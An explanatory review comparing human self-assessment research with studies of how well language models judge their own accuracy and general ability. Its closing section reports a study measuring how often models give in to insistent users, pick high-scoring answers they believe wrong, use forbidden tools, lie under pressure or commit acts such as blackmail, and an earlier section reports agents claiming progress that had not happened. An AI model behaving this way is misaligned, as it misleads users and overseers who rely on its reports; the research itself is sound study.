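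Brauer and colleagues surveyed 400 students of English at Iranian universities and found only a loose connection between impostor feelings and how competent the students thought they were. Impostor scores had a correlation of 0.45 with anxiety about speaking English, but only −0.15 with self-rated competence. With a correlation of −0.15, a student whose impostor score was one standard deviation above average would rate her English only about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers did not test the students' English, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were too low.

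An exam study that Noskeau and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring underestimation. Students with high impostor scores expected to do worse than other students but did about as well. This shows only that the two groups had different expectations, not that the first group underestimated itself. If everyone scored 70, and the first group had expected 70 while the others had expected 80, only the others misjudged themselves.

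People who score high on impostor scales may not feel like impostors in the original sense. In *The Impostor Phenomenon* (2000), Leary and colleagues found that high scorers rated themselves low and thought other people did too. People who believe this have little reason to fear being exposed as less able than others think.

### Sincere and strategic doubters

Playing down one's ability has social advantages. In *Factors influencing the effects of self-derogation on interpersonal impressions*, Higuchi, Kawamura and colleagues (2007) gave 209 Japanese students scenarios in which someone replied to praise. The students found people who answered modestly more likeable but less dynamic than people who talked themselves up. Predicting a poor performance also gives some protection, because other people will be less critical of a failure and more impressed by a success.

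*All Impostors Aren't Alike* (Leonhardt, Bechtoldt and Rohrmann, 2017) summarises a study in which Leary and colleagues asked students to predict their results on a test. When the predictions would be public and the experimenter expected a fairly poor result, students with high impostor scores predicted significantly worse results than students with low scores. They also played down the test's importance and questioned its validity. When students thought their predictions were anonymous, the two groups predicted similar results. The low public predictions therefore look like understatement. But Clance and Imes's patients kept their doubts secret, so not all such doubts are meant for an audience.

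Leonhardt and colleagues then looked for both kinds of people among managers. They took 48 managers with impostor scores above the sample median and grouped them statistically by their answers about mood, anxiety, self-evaluation, working habits and stress. The two resulting groups, of 22 and 26 managers, had similar impostor scores, but the 22 were much more anxious and unhappy, and their self-evaluations were about 1.7 standard deviations lower. The researchers called the 22 "true impostors" and the 26 "strategic impostors". They found a broadly similar division among another 41 managers.

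These data don't justify the word "strategic". Nobody varied the audience or measured the managers' performance, and the managers had little obvious reason to seem modest in an online survey. Many of the 26 may have had sincere but mild doubts that didn't trouble them much.

### How to separate belief from manners

A better way to tell whether people mean what they say is to vary one thing about the situation and see whether their low self-ratings change. Experimenters have varied who will see the ratings, whether people are paid for accuracy, and whether they know their real score.

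| Change | If low ratings rise | If they stay low |
|---|---|---|
| The answer becomes private | People were adjusting it for an audience | They may believe it, or be modest out of habit |
| Accuracy earns money | They were understating, or had not thought hard | They probably believe it |
| People learn their score | They had underestimated it | They judge the score harshly, or describe it modestly |

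### Paying for accuracy in Japan

Many psychologists have found that Japanese people rate themselves lower than Americans or Europeans do. Suzuki and Yamagishi (2004), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Effacement and Self-Enhancement among Japanese*, tested whether they meant it. They gave 110 participants a 20-question "cognitive ability test" and asked each whether they had scored above or below their school's average. Some participants received a fixed payment, while others earned a bonus if they judged this correctly.

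*The Cross-Cultural Generality of Self-Presentation Strategies*, by Suzuki, Yamagishi and colleagues, gives figures from a version of the experiment that they reported in 2002. Without a bonus, 71.8% of the Japanese students said they were below average, but with one, 69.2% said they were above average. If the paid answers were sincere, these students tended towards overplacement and had been hiding it.

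Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Modesty in self-presentation*, compared Japanese and American participants. When asked to rate themselves without being given a reason, the Japanese tended to give low ratings and the Americans, especially the men, high ones. When participants were paid for accuracy, the difference between the countries disappeared. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that modesty is a "default strategy" that Japanese people use to avoid offending others. Students in the 2002 version of the study had been modest even though the experimenters had largely guaranteed their anonymity. Anonymity may therefore not be enough to get a sincere answer, because people can stay polite out of habit.

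In a Korean study of cultural differences in the better-than-average effect, Lee (2014) encouraged modesty by prompting participants to put another person above themselves. After this prompt, they no longer tended to rate themselves better than average on negative traits.

The Japanese experiments don't show how far people had understated their ability, because the question had only two answers. A student should say "below" if she thinks she has a 49% chance of being above average, and "above" if she thinks she has a 51% chance. If many students were close to 50%, a slight habit of choosing the humbler answer could explain most of the change. The bonus may also have made them think harder about the test. Suzuki and colleagues also acknowledge contrary evidence from Steven Heine and others, who found signs of modesty in how quickly Japanese people judged themselves, which good manners explain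 less easily.

Duttle and Shichijo's *Default or Reactance?* (2015) reports an independent experiment with 100 German and 50 Japanese students. The students tried ten visual reasoning puzzles, then guessed their score and which fifth of their group they were in. Each correct guess earned 4 euros or 600 yen. The researchers had first asked about half the students how strongly they identified with their country. Among the others, the Germans placed themselves 0.42 of a fifth too high on average and the Japanese 0.08 too low. This gap between the two groups could easily be chance. But more of the Japanese were men, who tended to rank themselves higher. After adjusting for gender, the Japanese placed themselves 0.59 of a fifth lower than the Germans, which was close to statistical significance (p = 0.08).

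Duttle and Shichijo read their results as support for Yamagishi, but students in this half of the sample showed little modesty even without payment. When they ranked their maths ability and fitness unpaid, the two nationalities did not differ significantly either. By contrast, the 24 Japanese students who had answered the questions about nationality ranked themselves 7 percentile points below average in maths and 12 below in fitness without payment, but placed themselves almost a full fifth too high on the puzzles when paid. This fits the idea of a polite default, although the group was small and the paid and unpaid questions concerned different skills.

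The people who gave modest answers in Yamagishi's experiments were probably being polite. The experiments mostly concern people's rank on one unfamiliar test, so we can't conclude from them that Japanese modesty is always insincere.

### Women's ratings of their own results

Exley and Kessler (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, varied both the audience and the feedback. They gave American online workers 20 multiple-choice questions on maths, science and mechanical reasoning. On average, women got 9.9 right but guessed 8.8, underestimating their scores by about one question. Men got 9.3 right but guessed 11.1, an overestimate of nearly two.

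The workers then rated their agreement with "I performed well on the test" from 0 to 100. In one version of the experiment, with 302 people, they knew that an "employer" might see this answer and use it to decide whether to hire them and what to pay. Women's ratings were 12.7 points lower than those of men with the same score. In another version, with 304 people, there was no employer and the answer did not affect their pay. Men and women both gave lower ratings than in the first version, by similar amounts, and the gap was 13.5 points. This suggests that the gap does not exist only because men are more willing to boast for money.

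Exley and Kessler next told everyone their exact score and how it compared with the scores of 100 other people, then repeated the questions. The gap fell to 7.0 points in the version with employers and 8.0 in the private one. Part of the original gap therefore came from different beliefs about the scores, which the information corrected. The women now knew their scores, so underestimating them cannot explain the rest.

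The difference between men and women appeared only when people judged themselves. Exley and Kessler asked 597 people to rate another worker who, unknown to them, had the same score as they did, and men's and women's ratings differed by only 0.3 points. This suggests that women don't simply have a stricter idea of what "well" means. It's unclear whether women were too hard on themselves or men too generous, because there is no correct answer to whether 10 out of 20 is good. Telling people how others with their score had typically answered didn't close the gap.

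General female modesty is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap disappeared in a version of the study that tested the verbal skills of 305 people. Exley and Kessler think stereotypes about which subjects suit men and women are involved. They found the maths and science gap in children as well. Among 10,637 American school students, girls in every grade from sixth to twelfth rated themselves 10 to 12 points lower than boys with the same score. After the students learned their scores, the gap was 4 to 10 points.

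The women's low ratings look more like beliefs than the Japanese students' did, but they could still partly reflect a habit of modesty. In the private version, people earned the same 25 cents whatever they said, so they had no reason to boast but no reward for accuracy either. That is the situation in which Japanese students stayed modest. The guesses about the number of right answers were also unpaid, and paying for accurate ones would be a simple test of whether the women believed they had scored lower.

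Another result suggests that people who describe their performance in low terms don't always think their work is worth little. Exley and Kessler asked people what bonus they deserved for their performance, up to 100 cents, and promised that they could receive whatever they named. Across the private versions of the maths and science test, women and men with the same score asked for similar amounts.

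The lower self-ratings still made women less likely to be hired. Exley and Kessler had 298 people act as employers, who saw one self-rating for each worker but nothing about the worker's actual score. They were 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to hire women than men who had done equally well. Other participants, who saw the average self-ratings of men and women, predicted that the men had scored higher on average, although the two groups had done about equally well.

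## On particular tasks, do language models expect too much or too little of themselves?

Language models usually expect too much of themselves. In most tests, their average confidence is higher than their success rate, and the gap tends to be widest on tasks they mostly fail. They sometimes underestimate themselves, mainly on easy tests, and a few models do so more than the rest.

### Before starting work

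Barkan and colleagues tested models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude) on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

The researchers also ranked the models in each family by their scores on a mix of benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell at every step from the weakest to the strongest. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

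A smaller gap between predicted and actual success doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. Suppose two models both predict that they will solve 80% of a set of programming tasks, and one solves 40% while the other solves 60%. The second model is 20 points less overconfident only because it solved more tasks. This probably doesn't fully explain the Claude results, because the stronger Claude models also tended to be better at predicting which tasks they would pass. Most of the Claude models were still worse at this than several GPT and Llama models.

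Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had to work without their hidden reasoning in this experiment, so they may have been predicting how well they perform with it. But older models that never had hidden reasoning were overconfident too.

*Blind Spots* found the same overconfidence on longer command-line tasks, with a better measure of success. Three models attempted each task 32 times, so the researchers could compare a model's forecast with its actual success rate on that task, not with a single pass or fail. Adding the published gaps to the success rates gives the approximate forecasts:

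| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Forecast | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Easier | 73% | 86% | +13 |
| Tmax-9B | Easier | 55% | 77% | +22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Easier | 42% | 80% | +38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Harder | 62% | 77% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | Harder | 32% | 56% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Harder | 22% | 63% | +41 |

On the easier benchmark, the three models' forecasts are within nine points of each other, but their success rates differ by as much as 31 points. The small models were more overconfident mostly because they were worse at the tasks. For example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on a task about a server that checks access tokens, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

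The models' forecasts were lower on the second benchmark, which was harder. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its forecast by about 22, so its overconfidence hardly changed.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found much larger gaps between five models' stated confidence and their accuracy, averaging 60 to 78 points. One of the models, Google's small Gemma-3-4B, answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

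### During the work

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's forecasts to improve once it had seen the problem and tried a few things. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repairs, allowed up to 70 tool calls on each (a tool call is an action such as opening a file or running a test), and asked for a new estimate of the probability of success after every call.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

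At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on repairs that would succeed than on repairs that would fail, which made their forecasts better at distinguishing the two groups. Later, confidence in the failing repairs caught up, and the forecasts became worse at distinguishing the two groups than at the start. Several Sonnet models improved again when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answers.

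In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell below its success rate as the work went on. The experiments used different models and setups, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Results on household tasks were more mixed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that can interpret images on chores in simulated rooms. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or moved an object without an error message, but the model could usually see the result in its next view of the room. At each step, the model reported which parts of the task it had completed and predicted which it would complete by the end.

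The forecasts became more accurate as the work went on, but the models increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed setbacks. In a task that involves putting a key on a table, for example, dropping the key on the way would be a setback. These mistakes also made the forecasts of the final result too optimistic.

### Easy tests

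The clearest evidence of underestimation comes from question-and-answer tests. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. That average conceals large differences between the sets. For the five sets with fixed right answers, the results averaged over the 11 models are:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
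|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages from the SAT, an American college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |

On the two easiest sets, 10 of the 11 models were underconfident. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that also made more mistakes than the others. Average confidence was slightly lower on the SAT passages than on the logic puzzles, although the models did far better on the passages.

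A model can do well on a test without underestimating itself. Four of the eleven models solved 95% to 97% of the logic puzzles, but only one of the four, OpenAI's o3, was underconfident. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 95% with an average confidence of almost 100%. The other seven models solved 29% to 45% and were overconfident by 26 to 55 percentage points.

Some of o3's underconfidence seems to come from expressing about the same confidence regardless of how well it does. It scored 86% on the true-or-false trivia, 98% on the science trivia and 97% on the logic puzzles, but its average confidence was 82% or 83% on all three. Juslin and colleagues found something similar in people, whose average confidence was the same on hand-picked and randomly chosen quizzes.

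The question format may have contributed to the underconfidence. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to divide 100% among all the options. A model that puts 5% on each of three wrong answers, because it avoids writing zero, has only 85% left for the right one, so it will look underconfident on any test where it gets nearly every question right. This cannot be the main influence on confidence, because the logic puzzles had five options and still produced the largest overconfidence. But it could account for a good part of a 12-point shortfall.

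### Guessing when people will die

Comparing different tests is a poor way to study difficulty, because a reading test and a logic test also differ in many other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, which varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same.

In a typical question, the model must estimate the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and give the probability that its estimate is within five years of the truth. Other versions change the person's sex and current age, or replace five years with one, ten or 20. Getting within one year is very hard and getting within 20 is fairly easy, and the prompt includes the margin.

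The researchers did not need to wait for anyone to die. They calculated the true probability that each guess would be close enough from the US government's life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. For a person who has already reached age a, a guess of k and a margin of r years:

true probability = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, adding up every age i from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i will die at that age, and Sᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age a will reach age i. Suppose a woman is 99 and the model predicts that she will die at 100, with a margin of one year. The prediction is right if she dies at 99, 100 or 101. If qᵢ at those ages is 30%, 35% and 40%, the true probability that the prediction is right, and the one a well-calibrated model would assign, is 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.35) + (0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40), or about 73%.

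With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 11 points. The true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, while confidence rose by 46.

Most of this came from the chat models, which answer without a long period of reasoning. The five reasoning models did much better:

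| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row measures the hard-easy effect. A value of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success when questions get harder, and 1 means confidence does not fall at all. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with the margin. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05.

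The chat models and the reasoning models guessed ages almost equally well. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and even the chat models fell only about four percentage points short of that. The two kinds of model differed mainly in judging how likely their guesses were to be right.

The reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and were probably in some models' training data. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the answers for signs of memorisation. It found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models still had much weaker hard-easy effects (0.18 and 0.33) than most of the chat models, so memorisation cannot explain the whole difference.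 The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers excluded answers with any sign of memorisation.

### Is the pattern just noise?

Michael and colleagues think regression to the mean, which explains much of the hard-easy effect in people, is also the simplest explanation for the effect in models. On this view, confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does.

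LifeEval rules out one version of this explanation. Human quizzes exaggerated the effect by counting luck twice, since lucky answers made a question look easy and confidence look low. LifeEval avoids this because the margin and the life tables determine how hard a question is, and the researchers score each guess by its true probability of being correct.

The limits of the scale are a harder explanation to dismiss, because a model with a 92% chance of being right has much more room to guess too low than too high. But the reasoning models used the same scale and showed only a small effect, so the scale does not make a large effect inevitable.

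The remaining explanation is that the models' confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. "Noise" may be a misleading name for this, because the researchers set every model except o3 to give its most likely answer, which removes most of the random variation between runs. Claude Haiku 3 gave high confidence on easy and hard questions alike. It is more like a person who says "about 80%" to everything than one whose estimates vary randomly around the right number.

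People can show the effect without any bias if they cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. This explanation is weak for LifeEval because the question states how close a guess must be, and a guess is obviously less likely to be within one year of the truth than within 20.

Regression also does not explain why the chat models' confidence exceeded the truth by about 14 points overall. Michael and colleagues suggest that models are generally overconfident partly because of "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model lacks without being aware of it. On LifeEval, the chat models apparently had a roughly accurate estimate of when people die but underestimated how much lifespans vary. This looks like overprecision, although single answers cannot distinguish it from overestimation.

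### Are people better at noticing difficulty?

People may have been better at judging their own performance than models were in 2024. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. They compared the results with Moore and Healy's published figures for people. Both people and models showed the hard-easy effect, but people's confidence followed their actual scores more closely.

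For example, when Claude 3 Sonnet answered questions and gave its confidence in the usual way, it was right on 90% of the high-school biology questions and 29% of the expert physics questions. Its confidence barely changed between the two subjects, so its calibration error was 2 points in biology and 56 in physics.

All three models had a calibration error below 3 points in high-school biology, so any average underconfidence in that subject was also below 3 points. Xu and colleagues found clearer signs of underconfidence when the models estimated their scores without answering the questions.

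The comparison with people is loose. Xu and colleagues could not obtain Moore and Healy's original questions, so the people and the models took different tests. A model may also find expert physics hard for different reasons than a person does. The models sometimes did better on college questions than on high-school questions in the same subject, so a question's school level did not always match how hard it was for them.

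Other comparisons are more favourable to models. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Trent Cash and others in which people and models answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. The models' confidence was usually at least as accurate as people's. In both Cash's experiment and Xu's, many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

### Models that lean low

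Claude models appear several times among the exceptions to overconfidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from debugging and chess to proverbs and moral questions. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on several measures, including its effort, its ability to do the task and its confidence that it was right. The researchers converted these ratings into estimates of success, treating high effort as a sign of likely failure.

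Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings implied the following gaps, in percentage points:

| Rating | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | −16.9 | −6.0 |
| Ability | −8.4 | +16.8 |
| Confidence | −2.5 | +19.6 |

On the standard tasks, Claude was the only one of the 12 models whose ability and confidence ratings were both too low. Its confidence was only slightly too low, though, and whether the larger shortfalls in its other ratings show underestimation depends on what those ratings mean. An effort rating of 6 out of 10 is not an estimate of a 40% chance of being right, just as a person can work hard at a crossword and be sure that every answer is correct. The effort ratings are therefore poor evidence of underestimation, even if they help predict mistakes. The ability rating has the same problem to a lesser degree.

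All 12 models were overconfident on the hard tasks. Claude was the least overconfident, by 20 percentage points compared with 33 to 63 for the others, even though it got only about 28% of the tasks right, compared with about 38% for the GPT model and 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding each model's overconfidence to its accuracy implies average confidence of about 48% for Claude, 76% for GPT and 86% for Gemini. Unlike the command-line agents, these models differed in overconfidence largely because they gave different estimates.

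The grading may have made all the models look somewhat more overconfident than they were. For many tasks, a computer counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the expected text, so it could have rejected some correct answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that this method was probably stricter than the usual grading for the hard mathematics questions.

A later Claude model, Opus 4.6, was underconfident more consistently. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models three times each on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote themselves and kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, remembering particular words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

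The underconfidence was modest. Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error of about 7 points, so its average confidence was at most about 7 points below its accuracy. It also tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the best Brier score, 0.103. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

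Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored far worse, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and words from books. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser.

The better models underestimated themselves on the unknowable questions, one of which asked for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. They typically put their chance of being right at 25%, the figure their instructions gave for a random guess, but they were right far more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options contained clues, or some colours are more common for kiosks. The only human participant, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, got 28% of these questions right.

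That volunteer scored 0.105 on the whole test, nearly matching the two best models. One person is weak evidence about people in general, but the result suggests that a person can be well calibrated on these questions.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the strongest. The models in Xu's experiment date from 2024, and those in Michael's from 2024 and 2025. Barkan's newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, from late 2025. ConfidenceBench includes Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. All these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, so its gap between expected and actual performance may be a different size.

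Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models, including Fable 5.2's predecessor Fable 5. In one test, models had to read a value from a picture of a chart or table and answer a question about it. Most found this easy:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
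| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

Fable 5 made three mistakes in 102 answers, while its confidence implied about 11. Four of the six models were underconfident, so underconfidence on easy tests did not disappear with the models of 2025. The quiz had only 34 questions, each in three versions, so the smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy are uncertain.

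On the chart quiz, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost the same average confidence, but Gemini made about five times as many mistakes. Gemini's poor result is surprising because its preview version was among the best-calibrated models on ConfidenceBench. The quiz tested it on pictures, and its confidence may not have reflected how often it misread them.

Sánchez also gave five of these models and GLM-5.3 a harder test, in which they had to search a collection of financial documents and link facts from two to five look-ups to answer each question. When the collection included irrelevant documents, the models correctly answered nearly all the questions that required two look-ups but only 38% to 71% of those that required five. They expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a user could not have relied on it to find the mistakes.

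## Do language models know how capable they are in general?

Recent models seem to underestimate their general ability, even though they usually overestimate their chances on particular tasks. The evidence for this underestimation is much more limited than the evidence on single tasks, and most of it comes from quick experiments that Variengien published in December 2026. A larger study suggests why general self-descriptions might be unreliable, but it mostly concerns models' behavior rather than their skill.

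### Guessing a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The index on which Variengien's models guessed their own scores comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI and compares the index to an IQ test. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. The index therefore combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI works out how hard each one is by comparing models that took several of them. In simplified form, it fits a curve like this to each benchmark:

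expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's index score, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and s is how steeply results improve with ability. A model whose index score equals the difficulty should get 50%. If s is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should get about 88%.

The scale has no maximum, and its numbers are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The news site ProPakistani reported a record of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the current record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

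| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, so if their true scores are far apart, at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong.

Variengien then gave models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came from models finding out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date.

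Self-testing helped little, which is not very surprising, because a model that writes ten programming problems and solves nine has no information about how many GPT-5 would have solved, so it can't turn the result into an index score. Kruger's students had a similar problem when they ranked themselves as jugglers. A low guess on the index is closer to underplacement than to underestimating a test result, so it is compatible with overconfidence on tasks. A model could predict that it will complete 80% of a set of software repairs, complete only 50%, and still wrongly rate itself as weaker than GPT-5.

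A model could also guess low because it doesn't understand the scale. It might correctly believe that it is among the best models but not know that the best models now score above 170. Asking it to rank itself against named models would avoid this problem.

The index is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

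### An outdated self-image

Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves come more from what people have written about earlier AI systems than from the models' own behaviour. A language model learns about AI from text written before it existed. That text describes its predecessors' abilities and mistakes, so the model may assume it shares them.

Later training on difficult tasks doesn't necessarily correct this. Rewarding a model for solving a problem makes it more likely to use successful methods, but may not teach it that it can solve such problems. Variengien notes that models seem to have no memory of succeeding at millions of hard tasks in training. They are a little like a person with amnesia who can still play the piano but doesn't remember practising.

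In a programming forum post, *Why are LLMs misidentifying themselves?*, a user reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called itself Gemini 1.0 Pro, a predecessor, and said its knowledge ended in early 2023.

If this explanation is right, models should underestimate themselves more when AI is improving quickly. Suppose a model assumes that it is as good as the best model described in its training text. Its error is then the progress made since that text ended:

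underestimate = points gained per month × months since the training text ended

*LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists a training cutoff of 30 September 2024 and a release date of 7 August 2025 for GPT-5, a delay of just over ten months. The record on the index rose by 31 points between June 2024 and June 2026, or about 1.3 points a month, and then by 13 points in less than five months, or about 2.7 a month. A new model released ten months after its training cutoff would underestimate itself by about 13 points at the slower rate and 27 at the faster one.

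If Fable 5.2's delay was similar to GPT-5's, its training would have overlapped both periods. Assuming steady progress before June 2026, the record score when its training text ended would have been about 154, so it would guess about 20 points too low. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. If that relationship still held, a 20-point error would be four doublings, and a model able to do 16-hour tasks would think its limit was one hour.

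The real error could be larger or smaller than this calculation suggests. It would be larger because much of the text about AI describes models that were already old when the training text ended, since people have had longer to write about them. But a model may have learned that AI improves quickly and that developers release models months after their training text ends. It could then raise its estimate, as some of Variengien's models did when they discovered their training cutoff.

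An outdated self-image would also explain why Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. If both learned about AI from much the same text, they would have similar ideas of what an AI model can do, whatever their own abilities. The smaller model might then be more accurate by accident. If both estimated 154 and Haiku's true score were 155, Haiku would appear to judge its own ability accurately.

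### Other possible causes

Models may also misjudge their abilities because they can't identify which model they are. Variengien asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI to guess their identity, allowing several answers with a probability for each. The models correctly identified their family, but not their version or whether they were one of the family's larger or smaller models. The experiment left out the system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally give a model this information in a chat product, so users may see fewer such mistakes.

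A model that can identify its family, but not which member it is, might guess the family's average score. If the members score 150, 160 and 174, the average is about 161, so the strongest model would underestimate itself by about 13 points and the weakest would overestimate itself by about 11. This could explain why large and small models give similar guesses, but not why recent models generally guess too low. To explain the low guesses, models would also have to misidentify themselves as older versions, which is close to Variengien's explanation.

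Another possibility is that post-training teaches models to speak modestly about themselves. A model might then give a low estimate of its own score but a high one for the best AI model available today. If its picture of AI is out of date, both estimates should be too low. Simple experiments could distinguish these explanations:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
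| Outdated picture of AI | Ask for the score of today's best model | This guess is too low as well |
| Not knowing its size | Tell the model whether it is a large or small member of its family | Large models' guesses rise and small models' guesses fall |
| Trained modesty | Compare guesses about itself and about an unnamed model with the same release date | The guess about itself is lower |
| Unfamiliar scale | Ask for the scores of well-known older models | These guesses are wrong too |

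There could be more than one cause. A developer could test Variengien's explanation more directly by training two otherwise identical models on text that ends at different dates. If the explanation is right, the model trained on older text should give a lower estimate of its own abilities, even when the two models are equally capable.

### Do models know how they behave?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared questions about the model itself with questions about AI in general, to find out whether a model's predictions about its own behaviour contain any information about that particular model. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three of the strongest models of mid-2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each of these three with and without extra reasoning, making 12 versions in all.

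The researchers measured how often each model did something in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. In one test, the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and a user insisted that another answer was right. The researchers recorded how often the model gave in for each academic subject, such as law or chemistry. Accurate predictions would be higher for the subjects in which the model gave in more often.

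Only one of the nine tests measured skill, by recording how many questions the model answered correctly in each subject. Seven concerned giving in to users, choosing high-scoring answers the model believed were wrong, using forbidden tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, committing harmful acts such as blackmail, and showing bias in decisions about people such as loan applicants. The other counted how often the model, acting as an airline agent, handed customers over to a human.

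Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the real rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real rates, and a correlation of about 0 means they don't help identify where the behaviour is more common. Like AUROC, correlation measures discrimination. A model could have a perfect correlation even if all its predictions were 20 points too low, so the researchers also measured the average error and its direction.

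When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, so the predictions gave almost no indication of where the models were more likely to behave badly. Showing the models how they had behaved in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19, and showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

The researchers then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the model being tested:

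| Information provided | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

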